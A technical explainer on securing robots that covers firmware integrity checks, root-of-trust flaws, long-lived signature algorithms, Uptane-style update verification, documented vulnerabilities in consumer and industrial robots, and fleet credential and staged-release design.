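An intruder who takes over the application computer can write false log entries and link them with valid hashes. The safety controller should therefore keep its own log of the events it detects directly, such as use of the stop button or the programming switch.

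### What to do when a check fails

A motor drive's firmware can fail its start-up check because of a worn memory chip, an interrupted update or an intruder, and the check doesn't identify which. Keeping the robot still after a failure protects people, but it also means that anyone who can corrupt one byte of firmware can disable the robot. If the robot is allowed to move, it stays available but runs code that nobody has approved.

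Stopping a robot can be expensive. Quarta and colleagues quote a manager at the robot maker FANUC who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. They also describe how an intruder could keep a robot stopped by repeatedly tampering with its calibration data, which triggers the robot's protective checks.

Even so, stopping is usually the better choice. Without the check, someone who can corrupt the firmware could often replace it and take control of the robot, whereas with the check the robot stops instead. A robot that has just been switched on is also normally at rest with its brakes closed, so leaving it that way harms nobody.

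The robot doesn't have to treat every failure alike:

| What fails | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| **An app with no part in motion** | Starts without it |
| **Planning software** | Refuses automatic operation, but lets a person at the robot move it slowly within limits that the safety controller enforces |
| **Handheld panel** | Accepts no commands from it |
| **Motor drive or safety controller** | Keeps the motors off until a technician has repaired it |

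A second copy of the firmware can prevent most stoppages caused by accidental corruption. Suppose each robot's firmware becomes corrupted once in five years. A fleet of 1,000 robots then has 200 stoppages a year. If each robot can start from a spare copy, and someone repairs the damaged copy within a day, both copies on a robot will be bad at once only about once in nine years across the fleet. This estimate assumes that the copies fail independently. An attacker could corrupt both, so the running system should have no way to write to the spare. The spare also has to be recent enough to lack known flaws, or an attacker could roll the robot back to a vulnerable version by forcing it to start from the spare.

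A check can also fail while the robot is moving, for instance when the safety controller rehashes its code. An arm can then stop and apply its brakes, and a humanoid can kneel before its power goes off. A robot that is lifting a patient should hold its position and let staff lower the patient by hand. The few robots for which even holding position would be dangerous can finish the movement slowly, within limits enforced by hardware, and then stay stopped.

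Owners who lose money every time a robot stops will want a way to override the check. An intruder could also use an override that works over the network, so the override should require a person at the robot, allow only slow movement and expire after a few minutes.

### Flaws in the root of trust

All these checks depend on a root of trust, which can contain mistakes. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into data-centre processors. It checks changeable code and authorises firmware updates, according to NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design for Microsoft and reported 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication.

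AI models have since found another flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) describes a test of four ways to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work but rarely fails in the ways that automated tools look for. The simplest methods worked best. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known older bugs when researchers gave them the code without hints. The new bugs included the flaw in Caliptra, which now has a patch.

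A Caliptra flaw that became public in August 2026, and may or may not be the same one, shows how a root of trust can fail. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* explains that the chip's read-only code did not properly check where in memory the new firmware was stored, so an intruder could change the firmware after the signature check and before the chip loaded it. Attestation would still report the version that had passed the check, so the report would not reveal the change to the chip's owner.

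The intruder first needed control of other firmware on the same chip, which helps explain the medium severity score of 5.7 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026). The general remedy for this kind of flaw is to copy the firmware into memory that nothing else can write to, check it there and run that same copy. But this flaw was in read-only code, which can normally be corrected only in chips made later.

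Caliptra's flaws show that a public design can go through a professional review and still contain serious mistakes. They don't show that any particular robot is vulnerable, because Caliptra is not a robot component. The problem extends beyond Caliptra. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), an article from Intel, discusses five significant hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025.

The next stages of the chain can also fail. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source start-up code that underpins most server firmware. A robot whose application computer is built like a PC may also use EDK II. Google's AI tools found the same flaw independently. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned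 operating system while secure boot was on.

The error was in the code that starts a computer from the network. An attacker has to reach the machine during network start-up, and needs to know its exact firmware version to do more than crash it. ThreatRoundup reported no known real-world attacks. Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Until the fix arrives, an owner can turn off network start-up on robots that don't need it.

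A designer can prepare for such failures by using different chip designs for the application computer and the safety controller, so that one flaw doesn't compromise both. Limits built into the hardware, such as a gearbox that caps an arm at 0.5 metres per second, are even more useful because they still work if every signature check in the robot has failed.

### Signature algorithms in machines that last 20 years

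A robot built in 2026 may still be in use in 2046. Suppose its read-only code can check signatures with only one algorithm, and in 2035 someone discovers how to forge those signatures. For the remaining 11 years, anyone who knows the method can produce firmware that the robot accepts as genuine. The manufacturer can't change the read-only code, and new keys wouldn't help because the algorithm is broken.

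This risk became more concrete in early December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported on 4 December that leading AI companies had told the US National Security Agency of discoveries that threaten encryption systems. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, saying that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so robot makers can't yet tell whether theirs are affected. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to switch to these standards in the first half of 2027, but a robot with an older algorithm in read-only memory can't make that switch.

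Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Halving the strength of a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break leaves 2⁶⁴ steps. At a trillion steps a second, 2⁶⁴ steps take about seven months, while 2¹²⁸ would take about 10¹⁹ years. A manufacturer that had fixed HAWK in hardware would have been left with a weakened scheme that a software update couldn't replace.

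The most robust solution is to put two signature algorithms in the read-only code and require a valid signature from each. They should use different mathematics, so that one discovery is unlikely to break both. For example, the manufacturer could combine ML-DSA, a US standard based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), with SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. If one algorithm is broken, the other still protects the robot while the manufacturer decides what to do.

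This takes up much more space than a signature from an older elliptic-curve scheme, which is typically 64 bytes long. The middle version of ML-DSA needs 3,309 bytes and the most compact version of SLH-DSA needs 7,856, so the pair takes about 11 kilobytes. That matters little on an application computer, but a motor drive with 16 kilobytes of working memory would have to process the signatures piece by piece. The additional read-only code also increases the chance of a mistake that nobody can correct.

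The stages after the root of trust are easier to change because they sit in rewritable memory. The manufacturer can send a new boot loader that uses a new algorithm to check everything after it. It can also leave some fuses blank at the factory so that the robot can later accept a new key and permanently retire an old key or algorithm. Retiring a broken algorithm is essential, because an attacker can exploit it for as long as the robot accepts it, even if the robot also accepts the new one.

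The robot has to change to the new signature algorithm while the old one is still secure, because it uses the old one to check the instruction to change. Once attackers can forge signatures, they can send their own instruction and lock the manufacturer out. Requiring a person to turn a key switch on the robot before any fuse changes would prevent attackers from doing this remotely.

For robots with no spare algorithm, the manufacturer can put the root of trust on a small plug-in module and replace it when necessary. At one hour per robot, replacing the modules in a fleet of 1,000 would take 1,000 hours, far less than replacing the controllers. Anyone with a screwdriver could also swap the module, so if the safety controller finds a module it wasn't paired with, it should keep the motors off until a technician with the right key has approved the change.

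## Checking that an update is genuine and current

Secure boot accepts any code with a valid signature from the manufacturer, including old versions with known flaws. A robot must therefore check, before installing an update, that the update came unaltered from the manufacturer and is the version the manufacturer currently wants that robot to run.

### From the build server to the motor controller

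An update passes through several computers before it reaches a motor controller, and something different can go wrong at each step. A build server turns the engineers' source code into firmware. Another computer signs the firmware, and an update server stores it. The robot's gateway, which connects the robot to outside networks, downloads the firmware and sends it over internal wiring to the motor controller.

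| Point | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|
| **Build server** | Substitute code before anyone signs it |
| **Signing computer** | Steal the signing key and approve other firmware |
| **Update server** | Offer an old version, withhold a new one, or choose versions that don't work together |
| **Network or phone** | Replace, block or slow down the download |
| **Robot's gateway** | Pass altered firmware to the other parts, or install only some of the update |

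The official threat model for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, lists firmware update channels among the entry points for attackers, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026).

A rollback installs an older version that is genuinely signed but still has known flaws. Suppose version 8 of a robot's walking software fixes a flaw that let anyone nearby take control. An intruder who gets the robot to reinstall version 7 brings the flaw back without having to forge a signature or steal a signing key.

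Withholding an update is even simpler, because the intruder only has to keep replaying the last genuine message the robot received, which lists version 7 as the newest. The robot then reports that it is up to date, and its owner has no reason to doubt it.

Genuine versions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a new release might change the unit for joint speeds from radians per second to degrees per second in both the motion software and the motor firmware. If only the motion software installs, the old firmware interprets a command for 30 degrees per second as 30 radians per second, and the joint tries to move about 57 times too fast, even though both files have valid signatures.

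### Unitree's encrypted packages

Unitree encrypted its firmware packages, but its robots could not verify who had made them. NVD (2026) published the flaw on 27 February as CVE-2026-1442. Attackers could obtain the key material that protected the updates and alter a package, which a Unitree robot would accept. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's current products as of 26 February. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classes it as a hard-coded cryptographic key and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10.

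The robot needs a key to decrypt an update package, and in ordinary encryption the same key also encrypts it. Successful decryption therefore shows only that whoever made the package had the key. Anyone who recovers the key can unpack the firmware, change it and repack it, and the robot will decrypt the result as it would Unitree's own package.

Unitree's packages included something called a signature, but the original advisory, *CVE-2026-1442*, describes it as an MD5 hash, which anyone can compute for an altered package.

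According to the NVD entry, there was "no publicly-documented mechanism" at the time for inserting an altered package without the owner's knowledge. The flaw removed the check on a package's origin, but an attacker would still have had to trick an owner into installing the altered package or find another flaw to deliver it. An intruder who used Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU would not have needed the update system.

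The robots need a signature check. A new encryption key would not solve the problem, because the robots would have to contain that key too. The update that adds the check has to arrive through the old route, which provides no way to verify where an update came from. Owners should get that update directly from Unitree and ask for its hash through a separate channel. They should also ask whether their current version already checks signatures, since the February entry lists no fixed version.

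### Unsigned updates on an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found unsigned updates on two consumer robots, the Hypershell X powered exoskeleton and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. The third machine in this AI-assisted assessment, mentioned earlier, was a Hookii lawnmower with shared credentials that exposed the whole fleet.

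The AI agent, CAI, looked for network and wireless interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. It also helped take apart the manufacturers' phone apps and analyse their code. The researchers therefore observed some of their results on a robot and inferred others from code.

| Finding | Evidence | What the researchers did not show |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypershell updates have only a 16-bit checksum** | Analysis of the software | An exoskeleton installing altered firmware |
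| **A number conversion could reverse a Hypershell motor setting** | Reading the app's code | Any effect on a motor |
| **HOBOT's Bluetooth update service accepts unsigned data** | A test with harmless data | The robot running altered firmware |
| **HOBOT firmware downloads use plain HTTP** | Analysis of the update route | Anyone replacing a download on its way |

The Hypershell has two motors that help a person walk, each with its own controller. Altered firmware could make the motors push against the wearer's legs, and a checksum would not stop someone from passing off that firmware as genuine.

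The HOBOT test is stronger evidence, because a real update service accepted the data the researchers sent. The robot might still reject altered firmware later, for instance at startup, and a test with harmless data cannot show whether it would. The plain HTTP downloads are a separate weakness, because HTTP neither encrypts data nor confirms which server sent it. Someone who controls the network between the server and the robot could therefore replace the firmware. HTTPS would prevent this, but not an attack by someone who had taken over HOBOT's server. A signature made on a separate computer would protect against both.

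Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells a defence product called the Robot Immune System. A European grant for that product paid for part of the research, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such products should use AI agents of their own. These interests call for more caution about the speed claims than about the missing signatures, which another laboratory could check on the same products. The researchers put the agent's total time at about 7 hours, against an estimated 33 for human experts, but they note that these are not controlled measurements. An independent human team needed only about 5 hours to get similar results on the Hypershell.

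The researchers reported the flaws before publication, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers, because they think the CVE system does little to get flaws fixed. An owner who searches CVE records for either robot therefore won't find these flaws, and should ask the manufacturer how the robot checks its updates.

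### Dividing the authority to approve updates

Signing updates with a single key would have closed the gaps in all three products, but it doesn't prevent rollback or withheld updates, and anyone who steals the key controls every robot. The Update Framework is a public specification that addresses these problems for any software. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

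The framework divides the authority to approve updates among four roles. Each has its own keys and signs its own small file:

- **Root** lists the valid keys for every role.
- **Targets** lists the approved firmware files, with the size and hash of each.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets file, so that nobody can combine lists from different dates.
- **Timestamp** identifies the newest snapshot, and an automated process signs it again at short intervals.

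Each file has a version number and an expiry date. The robot stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower, which stops an intruder from replaying an old list. The expiry date limits how long an intruder can hide a new list. An intruder who keeps replaying the timestamp file can deceive the robot only until that file expires, whether that takes a day or a year.

Once the file expires, the robot can detect that something is wrong, but it still can't get the update. A sensible rule is for the robot to warn its owner immediately and keep running for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, before it slows down or stops. If every robot stopped as soon as the file expired, anyone who could cut a building's internet connection for a day could stop all the robots inside.

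Expiry dates also need a clock that an intruder can't change. Setting the clock back can make an expired list look current, and setting it forward can make every list look expired. Uptane, a version of the framework for vehicles, advises against using GPS as a secure time source because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. It recommends authenticated network time instead.

The framework keeps the most powerful keys offline, for example on hardware in a safe, and requires signatures from several of them. Uptane's deployment guide suggests five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for the targets role. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting any particular key in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least three of four keys is about 4 in a million, and at least five of eight about 5 in a billion. But if all eight keys are in the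 same office, one burglary could be enough. Requiring several signatures also doesn't help if a server holds the keys and signs automatically, since an intruder who takes over the server can use all of them.

To replace a stolen key, the manufacturer issues a new root file signed by enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A robot that went into storage with version 3 of the file and comes out when version 6 is current has to fetch versions 4, 5 and 6 in order, checking each against the one before. This works unless the thief has enough root keys to issue a root file too. The Update Framework describes safe recovery from that as "nearly impossible".

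### Uptane on a robot

Car manufacturers want to send different versions to different cars, and a server can only do this on demand if its signing keys are online. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems forced manufacturers to choose between this flexibility and protection from a break-in at the server. Uptane, which dates from 2016, avoids the choice by using two servers, called repositories:

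- The **image repository** lists every approved firmware file. People sign the list with offline keys.
- The **director** decides which of those files each vehicle should install now. It signs its instructions automatically with online keys.

A computer that runs Uptane's full checks installs a file only if both repositories give the same size and hash for it. The image repository can be public because its security doesn't depend on hiding the files. Hypershell's firmware was also public, which would have been much less of a problem with a signature check.

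*zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard for over-the-air updates in vehicles. The Uptane standard mentions medical devices and autonomous aircraft as other possible uses, and many robots are built in a similar way to a car, with one connected computer and many small controllers. Take an imaginary humanoid with a gateway, a motion computer that plans its movements, a safety controller and 25 motor controllers. An update would go through five steps:

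1. Each of the 28 computers signs a report of the version it has installed, and the gateway sends the reports to the director.
2. The director compares the reports with its records, works out which versions belong together, and signs an instruction for each computer by serial number.
3. The gateway fetches the lists from both repositories, checks that they agree, and downloads the files.
4. The gateway passes the lists and files on, and each computer makes its own checks.
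5. The robot installs the files while it is at rest with its motors off, and each computer reports its new version.

Most of the checks in steps 3 and 4 stop a particular attack:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| **Enough valid signatures** | Substituted code |
| **Version number of each list** | Replaying an old list |
| **Release counter of each firmware file** | Rollback, even by an intruder who controls the director |
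| **Expiry date** | Withholding updates without the robot noticing |
| **Match between snapshot and targets files** | Combining lists from different dates |
| **Hardware model** | Installing genuine firmware meant for another part |
| **File size and download speed** | Filling the memory with endless data, or a download that never finishes |
| **Agreement between the repositories** | Installing code that only one of them has approved |

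*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two papers that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because vehicles did not check properly during installation. Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard has computers compare release counters before they install a file. However, it only recommends that manufacturers include these counters, so a robot could comply with the standard and still lack this protection. Buyers should therefore ask about the counters specifically.

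Release counters can also block a rollback that the manufacturer wants. If version 9 makes a robot stumble, the manufacturer will want to return to version 8. Uptane allows this when both versions have the same counter value, so the manufacturer can leave the counter unchanged unless the older versions are dangerous. Suppose version 7 has a security hole and a counter of 2, while versions 8 and 9 both have a counter of 3. The robot can then go back from 9 to 8, but not to 7.

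### What the motor controllers should check

Uptane lets small computers do a partial check of only the director's targets file. Uptane's guide warns that someone with the director's key and access to the internal wiring could install malicious software on such a computer. The computer also has no really secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. These weaknesses may be acceptable in a car's seat heater, but a robot's motor controller can injure someone.

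The full check takes little processing time. With the thresholds in the guide and no change of root keys, a motor controller must verify three signatures from the director and five from the image repository. If each takes 50 milliseconds on a slow processor, all eight take 0.4 seconds, which hardly matters for an update that arrives once a month. Memory may be a bigger problem. If each signature combines the two post-quantum algorithms described earlier, all eight take up nearly 90 kilobytes.

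If a motor controller can't do the full check, the safety controller can do it instead. The safety controller can also use a wire to keep the motor controller's firmware memory write-protected until the check succeeds. An intruder on the gateway or the motion computer could still send altered firmware along the internal wiring, but the motor controller couldn't store it.

The director does more work because it has to verify a signature from every computer in every vehicle. *zk-ScalHard* treats this as a bottleneck for cars with 100 controllers and proposes a way to combine the signatures. For most robot fleets, the extra work is a minor issue. If 1,000 of the imaginary humanoids report once a day, the director has 28,000 signatures to verify, which takes 28 seconds at 1,000 a second.

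### When someone steals a server or a key

The Uptane standard assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, with any keys stored on it, but not both. For the imaginary humanoid, the consequences depend on what the intruder has:

| What the intruder controls | What they can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| **The network** | Delay updates | Install anything |
| **The director and its online keys** | Withhold updates, or choose a bad combination of genuine versions | Install new code on a computer that makes the full check |
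| **The image repository's server, but no offline keys** | Withhold updates | Approve new firmware, or choose what a robot installs |
| **One of the eight root keys** | Nothing until they have four more | Replace any other key |
| **One supplier's signing key and both servers** | Install their own code on that supplier's parts | Approve code for other suppliers' parts |

A compromised director is the most likely of these problems, because its keys have to be online. The intruder could recreate the mismatch between degrees and radians using only genuine files. Uptane requires the director to take account of conflicts between versions, but a compromised one can ignore them. To protect against this, the robot can carry a list of tested version combinations, signed with an offline key. If the versions installed on its 28 computers don't match an entry on the list, the safety controller keeps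 safe torque off active. The same check also catches an update interrupted by a power cut.

Attackers who obtain enough offline keys for the image repository are much harder to deal with. Uptane's guide warns that they could alter firmware without detection. It recommends that the manufacturer revoke the keys, restore the repository from an offline backup and update every vehicle by hand.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) mentions a symbolic proof of the Uptane 2.0 design and a simulated attack in which a team compromised Uptane repositories with malicious firmware. These results don't contradict each other, because a symbolic proof treats the cryptography as perfect and assumes limits on what the attacker controls. It therefore can't rule out a programming mistake or the theft of too many keys.

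### What robot makers document

It is hard to find a robot maker that documents a scheme like Uptane. Boston Dynamics comes closest, with a simpler design. According to its *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), each release for the Spot robot is a single file containing all of the robot's software. The company signs the file with a key used only for that product's releases and encrypts it with a separate key. The robot verifies the signature on the complete contents before installing them. Unitree's packages did not separate hiding the firmware from proving who made it. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) also describes signed and encrypted updates for the company's warehouse robot.

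A single update file is a good defence against incompatible versions, because the company can test the whole combination and the robot installs all of it. If something interrupts the installation, Spot returns to its last successful release. This keeps the robot working but leaves the old flaws in place, so the owner should check the version number afterwards.

An administrator uploads the file to Spot and chooses when to install it. Boston Dynamics argues that this avoids the security concerns of over-the-air services. There is no update server for an intruder to take over, but the administrator has to find out about new releases some other way. Someone who stole the administrator's password could try to upload an old, genuinely signed release. The white paper does not mention a release counter, an expiry date or a signing threshold. Spot may have some of these, so a buyer should ask about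 them, starting with whether the robot refuses a release with known flaws.

Smaller manufacturers might prefer to adopt an existing system. Airbotics' *uptane server* is an open-source update server built on Uptane, but its development has paused and its developers say it isn't ready for production use. Uptane's guide lists other open-source projects and some commercial products. These are mainly for vehicles, so a robot maker would still have to write and test the part that runs on its own controllers.

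### Genuine updates that do harm

All these checks establish who approved an update, but the approvers may not have known what was in it. If an intruder changes the code on the build server, the manufacturer's staff will sign the altered firmware with their offline keys, and both repositories will list the same hash for it. The Uptane standard does not cover attacks on the build system or malware inside a trusted package.

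A similar attack can start with the tools engineers use. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes research in which altered copies of the ROS 2 security tools leaked credentials while creating them. An intruder could then use the credentials to impersonate part of a robot on a network that its owner believed was secure.

The Uptane standard suggests combining Uptane with in-toto, which produces a signed record of the inputs and outputs of each build step. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) lists in-toto among the extensions that have appeared as more manufacturers adopt Uptane. If someone swaps a file between the compiler and the signing computer, the records no longer match. But an intruder who controls the computer running the compiler can produce a matching record for altered code. To catch this, the manufacturer can build the firmware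 on two servers with separate administrators and sign it only if the hashes are identical. The build has to be repeatable, so engineers must remove details that vary between builds, such as the date, from the finished file.

Two servers will also produce matching results when the source code contains a mistake. If an engineer types a braking delay of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.15, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels an extra 1.35 metres before it begins to brake. The update is still genuine and current, so only a review of the code or a test of the robot's braking would reveal the problem.

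## Limiting the damage when a fleet's servers or credentials are compromised

A manufacturer's server can often send a command or an update to every robot the company has sold, while a technician with a laptop changes one robot at a time. At 1,000 messages a second, the server reaches 10,000 robots in ten seconds. This speed helps the manufacturer distribute repairs, but it also lets an intruder who has taken over the server, or stolen a credential with the same authority, reach the same robots just as quickly.

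A credential shared by many robots is also easier to steal, because a thief can extract it from any of them. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having its credential extracted. In a fleet of 10,000, the chance of at least one extraction in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all the robots share a credential, one extraction is enough to gain control of the whole fleet. With separate credentials, thieves would gain control of an average of one robot a year.

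### How far the documented cases reached

The Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, used one set of credentials for the entire fleet. In their assessment of consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took these credentials from one mower and connected to the server that relays messages between Hookii and its machines. The server still had its default administrator password. The researchers listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them, though they don't describe moving other people's mowers. They don't report a fix. They also found that an outside computer had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes, so someone else may have got in before them.

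Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, a digital proof of identity, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that a researcher known as tokay0 told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. dates the fix to 20 July, a week after he published the flaw. SharkNinja made the change on its servers, so owners had nothing to install, but the fix came 20 weeks after the report.

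Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot, came with an undocumented remote-access service. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory based on work by Makris and Finisterre, explains that the service could give Unitree and anyone else with the right key complete remote control of the robot. Unitree cancelled the known key two days after the researchers reported the problem in March 2025. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service, because the exposure returns if Unitree ever issues another key.

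In 2026 Makris found that Yarbo's yard robots, which are much heavier machines, all had the same root password. The company had also left remote connections to them open. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* describes a demonstration in which Makris, in Germany, drove a 200-pound (91-kilogram) mower onto the chest of a reporter nearly 6,000 miles away. The reporter was unharmed. Yarbo's phone apps also contained server credentials, which NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* describes as identical for all users and devices.

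The next two cases affected fewer machines at once but show how an intruder can keep an owner out. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports a third flaw, besides the two described earlier, that could let someone with a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates Akerbeltz, a program that locks a Universal Robots UR3 arm and displays a message on its handheld panel.

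| Case | Authority exposed | Machines within reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hookii mower** | Sending commands with one shared credential | 267 connected mowers | None recorded |
| **Shark vacuums** | Sending commands to other owners' vacuums | Unknown; 673,816 replied to a probe | SharkNinja narrowed the permissions in July 2026 |
| **Unitree Go1** | Remote control through an undocumented service | 2 active robots, of 1,919 that had ever connected | Unitree cancelled the key and shut down the service |
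| **Yarbo yard robots** | Full control with one shared password | Thousands | Yarbo reset the passwords and disabled the remote connections in May 2026 |
| **Vision 60** | Steering the robot and shutting out its operator | One robot, from its local network | None reported by 27 July 2026 |
| **Akerbeltz** | Full control of the arm's main computer | One arm in the demonstration | No reply from Universal Robots by December 2019 |

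The numbers in the third column measure different things. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44 per cent) replied in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself so, as he said, the number an intruder could have controlled is hard to estimate. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

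The Go1 figures could mislead in the same way. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked. Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reports 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some let an intruder control a mower remotely. About 337,000 accounts could also be collected, but this doesn't mean that an intruder could have driven that many mowers.

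### A separate credential for each robot

A server has to check who is sending a message and whether that sender may send it. Hookii's server couldn't tell one mower from another because they all used the same credential. Shark's could identify each vacuum but didn't limit it to its own messages. A robot maker can test the second check by trying to send a harmless message from one of its own robots to another, which the server should refuse.

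It is safest for each robot to create its own private key in protected hardware and send the manufacturer only the matching public key. A thief who copies the server's list of public keys then can't use them to impersonate a robot, although an intruder who controls the server could still register a new key. Guidance from AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud business, covers ways to give each device a unique certificate and key during manufacture.

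Yarbo (2026) accepts that the main findings about the flaws are accurate and promises each device its own credentials, derived from the device's identity. Deriving credentials this way is secure only if the calculation also uses a secret, since serial numbers are often printed on the machine. But anyone who steals that secret can calculate the password of every robot, so it needs as much protection as the old shared password did. In a later progress report, Yarbo lists the new credentials as still in development and promises that it will be able to replace or cancel each one separately.

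A key theft is easier to respond to if each robot has its own key that can be cancelled separately. In a fleet of 10,000, the manufacturer can then block the one robot whose key leaked and leave the other 9,999 working. Blocking a shared key would disconnect all 10,000, including those that need the connection to receive a new key.

Support staff also need narrower access. Once a robot's owner agrees, an engineer who has to examine it should get a credential that works only for that robot and expires after a few hours. Yarbo plans to record who connected, why and when. These records should go to a computer where support staff can't alter them.

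### Commands a server should not be able to give

An intruder may take over the server itself, even if its credentials are strong. The robot therefore has to limit what even a genuine server can make it do. The safety controller should enforce those limits, because an intruder may also control the application computer.

| Message from the server | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| **A task or destination** | Accept it within the limits that the safety controller enforces |
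| **A lower speed limit, or a stop** | Accept it, and move to the safe state after a stop |
| **A higher speed limit or larger workspace** | Refuse it unless a person at the robot approves |
| **A restart after an emergency stop** | Refuse it until a person resets the stop at the robot |
| **New code for the safety layer** | Store it, but install it only after a person at the robot approves |

The Yarbo case shows why the restart rule matters. Makris said that if somebody pressed the mower's emergency stop button, an intruder could send another command to turn the machine back on. A stop that a remote command can cancel may be worse than no button, because someone who has pressed the button may reach towards the blades.

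An intruder can also misuse the commands in the second row to stop the whole fleet. If each of 10,000 robots then needs a two-minute reset by hand, recovery takes 333 hours of work, and the intruder can stop them all again. Robots should therefore be able to work without the server, so that an owner can disconnect them and keep using them.

The stop must also work when the robot is offline. A stop button in a phone app may send its command through the manufacturer's server, so it would fail if the internet connection did. The Vision 60's emergency stop command uses the same unprotected interface as steering, so an operator shouldn't assume the robot has an independent stop unless Ghost Robotics documents one.

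To guard against an intruder who cuts off the operator, the operator's controller can send the robot a signed message several times a second, each with a new number so that an intruder can't replay an old one. If no valid message arrives for half a second, the robot stops. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.75 metres before it begins to brake. The signature is essential because the intruder on the Vision 60 could replace the operator's messages with others. Someone who jams the radio can still stop the robot, which is inconvenient but usually much safer than letting them drive it. A button on the robot, wired to cut the motor power, can stop it if the controller has failed.

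### Consent from someone at the robot

An update that would change the safety layer should wait for approval from a person who can see the robot. Whether an update needs this approval must depend on which memory it would change, because an intruder could label an altered speed limit as a language pack.

Approving an update at every robot is slow. If one key switch covers 20 robots in the same building, a fleet of 10,000 needs only 500 approvals, which take about 42 hours in total at 5 minutes each. An intruder who deceives one person can then reach 20 robots instead of one, but not the whole fleet.

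The person with the key usually can't tell whether new code is safe, and will probably approve an update that looks genuine. Requiring their approval still helps because someone can clear the area first, and because a compromised server can't control how quickly robots install the update. If owners approve an update evenly over 20 days and somebody discovers after two days that it is malicious, about 1,000 robots in a fleet of 10,000 will have installed it. However, some owners may never approve any updates, and their robots will keep the flaws those updates would have fixed.

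### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets an update first and is monitored for trouble before the rest get it. Suppose a new version of the walking software has a defect that causes one incident per 1,000 robot-days, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. Running that version for two days on all 10,000 robots in a fleet would lead to 20 expected incidents over 20,000 robot-days, compared with 0.2 over 200 robot-days if only 1 per cent of the fleet ran it.

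But the small number of incidents also makes the defect hard to notice. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−n/1000)

where n is the number of robot-days. For 200 robot-days this is about 18 per cent, so the defect passes the first stage unnoticed 82 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of noticing it takes about 3,000 robot-days, which means 30 days with 100 robots or three days with 1,000. Either way, the manufacturer should expect three incidents during the test.

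A second stage improves the odds:

| Stage | Robots | Days | Expected incidents in this stage | Chance of noticing the defect by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| **10 per cent** | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| **Whole fleet** | 10,000 | 2 | 20 | Almost 100% |

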